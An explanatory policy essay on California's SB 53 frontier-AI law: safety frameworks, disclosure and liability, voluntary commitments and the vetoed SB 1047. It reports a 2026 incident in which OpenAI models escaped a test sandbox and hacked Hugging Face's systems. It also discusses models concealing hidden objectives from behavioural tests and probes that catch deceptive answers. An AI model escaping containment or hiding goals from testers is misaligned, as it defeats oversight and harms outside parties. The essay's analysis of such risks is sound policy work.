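# Making frontier-AI safety frameworks legally binding: disclosure and liability in California's SB 53

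## What safety frameworks, disclosure duties and liability are

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its most capable models for catastrophic risks and what it does to limit those risks. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish them since 1 January 2026. The act is one answer to the question of whether a company's published safety promises should be legally binding and, if so, what they should oblige it to do. Legislators elsewhere face the same question. A law could require a company to tell the truth about its safety work, to do what it promised, or to pay for the harm its models cause, and it could impose any one of these duties without the others.

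SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has annual revenue above $500 million, and the heavier duties apply only to this group. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The frameworks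 that SB 53 requires therefore do not have to cover harms such as a hiring tool's bias or a chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient.

### What a framework contains

SB 53 calls a safety framework a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, drawing on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their account, a framework should describe how the developer looks for risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use, and who inside the company decides and who checks the decision. Its central rule is that if a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection has to reach a matching level. A developer that cannot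 provide that protection should pause development or deployment until it can.

Most frameworks express the "if" as a capability threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and defines a capability threshold as a point at which a specific AI capability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if, in scenarios DeepMind has worked out beforehand, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to the threshold, and sets an alert level meant to go off before the model can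 cross the threshold between two rounds of testing. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan.

Once a model reaches the threshold, DeepMind applies two kinds of safeguard. The first protects the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone who steals them can remove the protections the developer trained in. For this threshold DeepMind recommends "security level 2+", which builds on a scale from the research institute RAND and may include background checks on staff and 24-hour response to intrusions. The second guards against misuse by customers, for instance through monitoring, user verification and training the model to refuse. DeepMind tests these measures and writes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may release the model externally only after an internal governance body agrees that the risk is acceptable.

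The document gives DeepMind considerable discretion. The company may use weaker security than the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because rival models with similar capabilities are no better protected. It also takes into account the safeguards on other companies' public models when it decides how much risk its own release would add. The framework does firmly require an internal decision before release, so releasing a model without one would plainly depart from it. An outsider would find it much harder to test the quality of that decision against the text, because "acceptable" means what DeepMind's own reviewers find acceptable.

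Other companies structure their frameworks differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels, each with specific commitments. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports.

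Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. However, the criteria come from industries that have had decades of accidents to learn from. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and several companies have since replaced the versions scored. The most useful finding for the legal question is that most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating such a text.

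### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. That version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind released the first version of its framework on 17 May 2024, as listed on its *Frontier Safety* page.

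Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. This turned the practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm. The text of the promises is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Further organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

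Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and how the company would stay below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They could change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly.

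The Seoul commitments were voluntary. A signatory that missed the deadline for publishing a framework broke no law, and the commitments gave nobody the power to make it publish. When METR compared the published frameworks, with Anthropic's policy then at version 2.2, it found twelve, including those of ten of the sixteen original signatories. The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai. METR may have overlooked a document, and some of the six may have published one since.

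California's legislators gave this unevenness as a reason for SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, they acknowledge that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but add that not all developers reported consistently and fully enough to protect the public.

### Three legal instruments

A change legislators made while drafting SB 53 helps distinguish these instruments. SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. An early version of SB 53 required them only to make disclosures about shutdown, not to maintain the technical ability to do it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of that version. A developer with no means of switching off its model could comply by saying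 so. Developers break a disclosure duty by keeping silent or publishing something false, whether or not anyone comes to harm.

Under an own-framework duty, a developer writes its own safety framework and the state requires the developer to follow it. If the framework promises a working shutdown procedure, the developer breaks the law as soon as it lets that procedure lapse, even if nobody has been harmed and the state never required such a procedure. A rival whose framework doesn't mention shutdown does not breach the duty by having no procedure.

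SB 53 took that route on purpose. The same committee's analysis of the near-final text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get powers to check their claims. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

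Liability for harm requires an injury, so a developer that ignored its safety framework without hurting anyone would owe no damages. If a runaway model did hurt someone, that person could sue the developer, and a court would decide whether the developer's conduct or product caused the harm and whether the developer is legally responsible for it. The framework might serve as evidence, but a developer that had followed it fully and disclosed everything could still lose.

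| Instrument | What breaks it | Who can enforce it | When it acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Silence, or a materially false or misleading statement | The state; under SB 53, only the Attorney General | Mostly before harm, though reports of incidents follow an event | Civil penalty |
| Own-framework duty | Conduct that departs from the developer's own published framework | The state; under SB 53, only the Attorney General | Before harm, or where no harm ever occurs | Civil penalty |
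| Liability for harm | Careless conduct that causes damage or, in some cases, damage without any carelessness | The injured person and, in some cases, the state | Usually after harm, though the prospect of paying may encourage care beforehand | Damages, or a court order to stop or change the conduct |

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, where that failure harms someone whom the law protects. In a negligence claim against a developer, the injured person has to prove what the developer did wrong as well as what the model did.

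Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it in only a few kinds of cases, mainly those involving certain defective products and abnormally dangerous activities.

A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a rule, in an amount that a statute fixes or caps. It does not compensate victims, and the state can usually claim it without showing that anyone suffered a loss.

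A private right of action is an injured person's right to sue under a particular statute. If a statute does not provide one, only public officials can enforce it, and the injured person has to look for a claim in another area of law.

SB 53 imposes a duty to disclose and a duty on developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It leaves enforcement of both to the Attorney General, who can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. It gives people injured by a frontier model no new claim, and the only private suits it provides for are by employees whose employer stops them from reporting dangers or violations, or punishes them for doing so. Under section 5(c), the new duties add to those under other law and leave existing rights and remedies unchanged.

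SB 53 does not create a duty of care, which is the first element of a negligence claim. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mistakenly says that the act's standard of catastrophic risk creates a "duty of care" for regulators and courts to assess. The closest the act comes is a statement in its opening findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but such findings explain why the legislature acted and do not impose obligations on anyone.

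The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* makes a different mistake about New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision at the time. It classifies the bill's ban on deploying a model that poses an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" as "strict liability", but deciding whether a risk is unreasonable is much like deciding whether someone was negligent. That version of the bill imposed civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Taken literally, the label would mean that victims could collect compensation without proving fault, but the penalties would have gone to the state, and the ban depended on how the developer had judged the risk.

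## The arguments for and against making the frameworks binding

Supporters of binding frameworks usually begin with competition between developers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Testing and safeguards cost a developer time, computing power and money.
2. A developer that pays these costs while its rivals do not may lose customers and investment to them.
3. A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, including when the promise becomes expensive to keep.
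4. Developers will therefore tend to drop their promises when the commercial stakes are highest, unless the law holds them to what they promised.

Several companies' frameworks make allowances for competitive pressure. Stelling and colleagues collected clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour. Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it could lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total risk. Meta's threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival released an equally capable one. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance for competitors' models in version 3.0 of its framework.

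These clauses make each company's standard depend on everyone else's. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own weak safeguards add little danger, and a third can cite both. Each decision may look reasonable judged by the risk it adds, even as safeguards weaken across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends this flexibility. Stelling and colleagues report its argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. One could add that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But this reply accepts that competition pushes standards down, so it is a much better objection to binding one company alone than to binding all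 of them.

The best evidence that companies have weakened their promises comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger limit. Some of the four had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the graders, told the institute that companies were now planning to release systems even when it was "demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities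 grow* (2026), took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The grades are judgements, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A company may also revise a promise because it has learned that the promise was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues allow for this, and note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for removing its unilateral pause commitment. They found no clear justification for the changes at xAI, which replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025. Its promise to immediately notify law enforcement became a statement that it may do so.

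The fourth step of the argument is weaker than the other three. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The act did not stop this because it requires a developer to follow its current framework but allows the developer to rewrite it. Such a duty prevents a company from quietly ignoring a promise but does much less to prevent it from openly withdrawing one.

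### Protecting the careful company

Some supporters argue that a common legal duty would help the companies that already take care. If every developer has to bear the same costs, a careful company no longer has to choose between safety and market share. The companies' own statements support the premise that they now face this choice. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to the Future of Life Institute. Neither offered to stop first, and both set the condition that several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms.

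Binding rules can stop rivals from undercutting a careful developer's safeguards if they set a common standard, but SB 53 mostly does not set one. Suppose one developer promises three months of outside testing before each release and its rival promises none. The duty to follow one's own framework obliges the first developer to wait three months and leaves the rival free to release at once. The careful developer's promise therefore exposes it to a legal risk that it would not face under a voluntary system and that its rival does not face. SB 53 does require both to publish a framework and report on their models, which helps a company that was already open about its work. To prevent undercutting on safeguards, legislators would have to require minimum safeguards from every developer.

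### The record of voluntary promises

California's legislators also pointed to the unevenness of voluntary reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using promises older than the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, had promised the White House that they would, among other things, attack their own models to find weaknesses, secure their model weights and report publicly on capabilities and limitations.

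The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point only if they found enough evidence there that the company had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

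The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Companies are therefore uneven in the way that worried California's legislators, at least in what they publish.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with eleven of the sixteen getting zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because none of the other five companies met all three indicators. Some of the high scores also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them got those points automatically because they don't make models that generate either.

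A zero in this study means that the public record did not confirm that a company kept a promise, but the company might have kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The study is therefore strong evidence that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies keep voluntary promises, but weak evidence that companies break them. This supports a duty to disclose more than it supports a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks.

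Two researchers scoring the same public record with the same criteria disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues name the commitments' vague wording as a main cause. A court deciding whether a developer had followed an equally vague framework would face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish what they did, for instance six months after making a commitment.

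Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary commitments also have advantages. Companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different laws. They add that most AI policies, whether voluntary or mandatory, are too recent for anyone to have measured which kind works better.

### "Trust but verify"

The argument that most influenced SB 53 is that the law should begin by requiring disclosure. A government learns of a developer's test results, training records and near misses only if the developer publishes them or they leak. Legislators need this information to write rules that fit the risks, but developers have commercial reasons to keep some of it private.

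In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, so the lack of reports from other developers was not evidence that their models had stayed contained.

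The fullest statement of this reasoning is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for the report. The final version appeared on 17 June 2025. It does not endorse or oppose any bill, but its principles resemble much of what SB 53 later required.

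Bommasani and colleagues start from the premise that frontier AI could bring large benefits and severe, possibly irreversible harms, and that experts disagree about how likely the harms are. Because waiting for the harms to occur would be a poor way to settle that disagreement, they count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence for policy, alongside harms already observed. They also argue that early choices about a technology and its rules are hard to reverse, as the development of the internet showed.

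Their next premise is that the industry is systematically opaque in important areas, such as how developers acquire data, secure their models and test them before release. They conclude that the state should require companies to publish what they know and should give outsiders ways to check it, an approach they call "trust but verify". They propose whistleblower protections, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

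Ziosi and her co-authors at Carnegie call the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may expose the public to serious harm. A disclosure duty lets a legislature act early with fairly little downside, because the reports should help legislators decide whether stricter rules are needed. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, works at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53.

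This answer to the dilemma works only if the relevant information reaches the state before a catastrophe and legislators act on it. SB 53 did not meet the first condition in the July escape. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI itself revealed its part in it. A critic can fairly say that California relied more on trust than on verification. The reply is that the incident became public anyway and quickly led to proposals to amend the law, which is roughly how a policy of learning from evidence should work, though in this case the evidence came from a voluntary disclosure.

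### Whether anyone can test for the risks

One technical objection is that the science of testing AI models is too young to support legal duties. Bommasani and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. If a law requires tests before anyone knows how to test well, companies may keep running the required tests after better ones become available, and the public may mistake a passed test for proof of safety.

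Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the argument most precisely. Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that a tester gives the model a task and observes the output. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, because the tester can watch the model use it, but they cannot show that a model lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one.

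Seth and Sankarapu think examining a model's internal workings may eventually help. They cite an experiment with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity rather than its words. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers needed access to the model's internals, which independent testers do not normally get under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu also accept that such methods are not mature enough to close the gap on their own.

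They rate SB 53 among the laws with the widest gap between the claims at stake and what outsiders can check. That rating needs qualifying, partly because they group civil penalties with the features of SB 1047 that legislators dropped, although SB 53 does impose them. More importantly, SB 53 requires a developer to publish its methods and follow them, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. A developer can truthfully state that it ran a particular test and that the test has known limits. The objection is therefore strong against treating a published test result as proof of safety, but weaker against the duty to publish the result.

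The immaturity of the science seems to excuse weak risk analysis more than weak governance, judging by the scores from Stelling and colleagues. A company that matched the best of its peers on every measure would reach only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. It would reach 75% for governance, meaning who decides, who checks and who can object, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although banks and nuclear operators have used internal auditors for decades.

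The objection that legislation could freeze bad tests into law is strong against a law that sets numerical danger thresholds or prescribes particular tests, but much weaker against one that requires a named person to be responsible for a release decision, or an auditor to check whether the company followed its own procedure. SB 53 avoids most of this danger by letting developers choose their own tests, though they may choose poor ones.

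### Who can afford to comply

Opponents also argue that safety rules, even well-intentioned ones, can protect the largest companies from competition. Compliance requires lawyers, security staff and monitoring systems, and much of that cost does not shrink with the size of the company, so a small developer may not be able to afford what a large one can.

OpenAI made this argument in 2025, while lobbying against SB 53. In a public letter to Governor Newsom, it wrote of compliance costs, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, the company asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes both positions. In a post of 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's global affairs team said that SB 53 should cover models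 still in training or testing, and presented its support for the law as a way to raise safety and security standards across the industry. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Independent developers and start-ups would have to spend more on staff, monitoring technology and internal reviews, all of which slow development. OpenAI has similarly said that its own new safeguards required "substantial engineering work", used meaningful amounts of computing power and delayed its research at great cost. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

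SB 53 partly addresses this objection by exempting developers below a revenue threshold from publishing a safety framework. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The heavier duties in the law Newsom signed therefore mostly did not apply to the early-stage teams in the 2025 letter. But Kimura fears that legislators will later extend stricter requirements to more companies, which a revenue threshold would not prevent.

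OpenAI's change of position has at least three plausible explanations. The company may have learned from the attack that testing can endanger outsiders. It may want to show regulators and investors that it takes the incident seriously, or it may see an advantage in rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Public statements aren't enough to tell which of these motives applied, but legislators can judge the proposal without knowing. If monitoring models during training would have caught the July escape, the rule has value whoever asked for it. But a legislature should be careful about accepting a company's own definition of which incidents count, since the company has a stake in that definition.

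### Whether anyone uses the disclosures

Even an honest report changes nothing if no one reads it or can act on it. Critics argue that under disclosure laws, a company often publishes a document and the regulator records that it exists, but the company's conduct stays the same.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which laws requiring developers to describe their training data can fall short. First, a law may require information that does not serve its stated purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of training data, which can tell people that a dataset includes personal information but does not let them check whether it includes their own. Second, a law may provide no practical way to catch false statements. Outsiders usually cannot reconstruct a model's training data by questioning the model,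 because it can retain a text without ever reproducing it. Third, accurate information may reach the public without changing what developers do.

Research on older disclosure laws gives reason to doubt that requiring disclosure will work. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Fung and others of 18 transparency policies, which found that disclosures were frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. They also cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find the flood of mandatory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. Shen and colleagues' main comparison is with nutrition labels, and they show that the government has trouble making sure even these are accurate. Food labels are easier to check, since an inspector can buy a packet and analyse its contents. Nobody can check a developer's account of its internal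 tests this way without the developer's cooperation.

The complaint that ordinary people ignore disclosures applies only weakly to SB 53. A nutrition label has to work for a shopper who spends a few seconds on it, but the useful readers of a safety framework are regulators, researchers, journalists, insurers and rival developers, who have the time and training to compare documents. The problem of verification applies almost completely, and may be worse, because much of what matters in a frontier developer's safety work happens before the public can use the model.

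Some evidence suggests that specialist readers can use corporate disclosures. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen of the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index gave social movements information that was clear, newsworthy and flexible enough to use in campaigns. This supports the idea that a disclosure needs an intermediary who turns it into a comparison. However, the finding concerns campaigners and does not measure how much the companies changed.

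The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frontier-AI frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing fits the view that legal duties make companies write more. But the institute also says that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. Four of the five companies also weakened their pause pledges. We can't tell what the companies would have published without the laws, because there is no comparable group of developers not subject to them. At most, the record suggests that a duty to publish has improved the documents faster than it has strengthened the commitments in them.

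Shen and colleagues argue for disclosure laws that start from a specific goal, require the information needed to meet it, and give someone the means to verify that information. By this standard, SB 53 is better at letting the state compare a developer's conduct with its promises than at making that conduct safer. The published framework gives the state what it needs for the comparison, but whether the conduct becomes safer depends on what the developer promises.

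### State rules or a national rule

Some opponents of SB 53 accept binding duties but think only the federal government should impose them. They argue that developers sell the same model in every state, so fifty different laws would multiply the cost of compliance without making the model any safer. They also argue that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and that national security agencies have information about weapons and cyberattacks that states lack. OpenAI leaned towards this view in 2025, when it pressed for fewer state-level requirements. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety requirements and withdrew its opposition to four California bills.

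Bommasani and colleagues agree that conflicting state laws would burden developers, but they conclude that states can try out new policies while working to make them compatible. Ziosi and her co-authors report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and they expect California's experience to give Congress evidence for a federal law. Having several laws is less of a burden if the states copy each other closely, because a developer can then meet most of its duties with one framework, but the objection is stronger if each state adds its own thresholds and definitions. In either case, accepting only national rules would leave the United States with no binding rule until Congress passes one.

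Anthropic has supported state legislation more consistently than OpenAI, and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. In its earlier safety policy, Anthropic committed that if it lowered its safeguards because competitors had weaker ones, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the United States government to regulate. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed the company to placing outside evaluators inside its operations.

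Independent critics doubt that such statements are a good guide to behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told KQED after the July attack that OpenAI was in effect admitting it did not know how to stop its models from doing the same thing again. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it in the same report as a meaningful law that the governor would sign, and said the work was not finished.

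## How California moved from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 1047 would have set a standard of care for every developer it covered and let the state seek large penalties from a developer that fell short of it and caused harm. SB 53 mostly leaves each developer to write its own standard. Legislators also dropped several parts of SB 1047 besides its liability provisions, which were more limited than many reports suggest.

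### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

SB 1047's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could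 reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. To decide whether a developer had met this duty, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If a company's protocol was much weaker than its rivals', the Attorney General could have used that as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care.

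Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. Many of the voluntary frameworks would probably have failed that test because they used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

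SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess whether a model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance.

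Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill counted four kinds of event as incidents:

- a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request;
- theft, escape or unauthorised use of the model's weights;
- a critical failure of the controls on a model;
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm.

In each case the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but nobody had to have suffered one.

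### When the state could have sued

SB 1047 gave injured people no new right to sue. The Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to stop. But to collect a civil penalty from a developer for breaking its safety duties, the Attorney General had to show that the violation had caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety.

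Under SB 1047, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

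SB 1047 would have made developers liable only if they violated its requirements, a condition that press accounts tended to leave out. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) says the bill would have held large companies "liable for harm caused by their technology". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) is closer, since it mentions the Attorney General and imminent threats, but it also describes liability as depending on what the model does. Taken literally, both articles wrongly describe strict liability. A developer that had taken reasonable care and met its other duties would have owed nothing under SB 1047, even if its model had contributed to a disaster.

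Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes SB 1047 as creating "a form of liability". In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi notes that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The bill therefore applied this familiar standard to a new kind of risk and let the state enforce it.

The press correctly reported that the harm did not have to be catastrophic. A developer's violation that injured one person or damaged someone's property was enough for a penalty, although the duties were meant to prevent much larger harms.

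Earlier versions of the bill were stricter in some ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis, describes a version requiring "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce a dangerous model. That standard is closer to a guarantee about the result, while reasonable care concerns only the developer's conduct. The June version would also have let the Attorney General seek deletion of a model and its weights. Wiener had therefore made substantial concessions before the bill reached the governor.

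### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

1. The bill singled out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.
2. The bill took no account of whether anyone used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system.
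3. Rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and should keep pace with the technology.

Newsom did not cite liability as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, nor did he object to its duty of reasonable care, audits, shutdown requirement or penalties. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" and that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that the state should leave regulation to the federal government.

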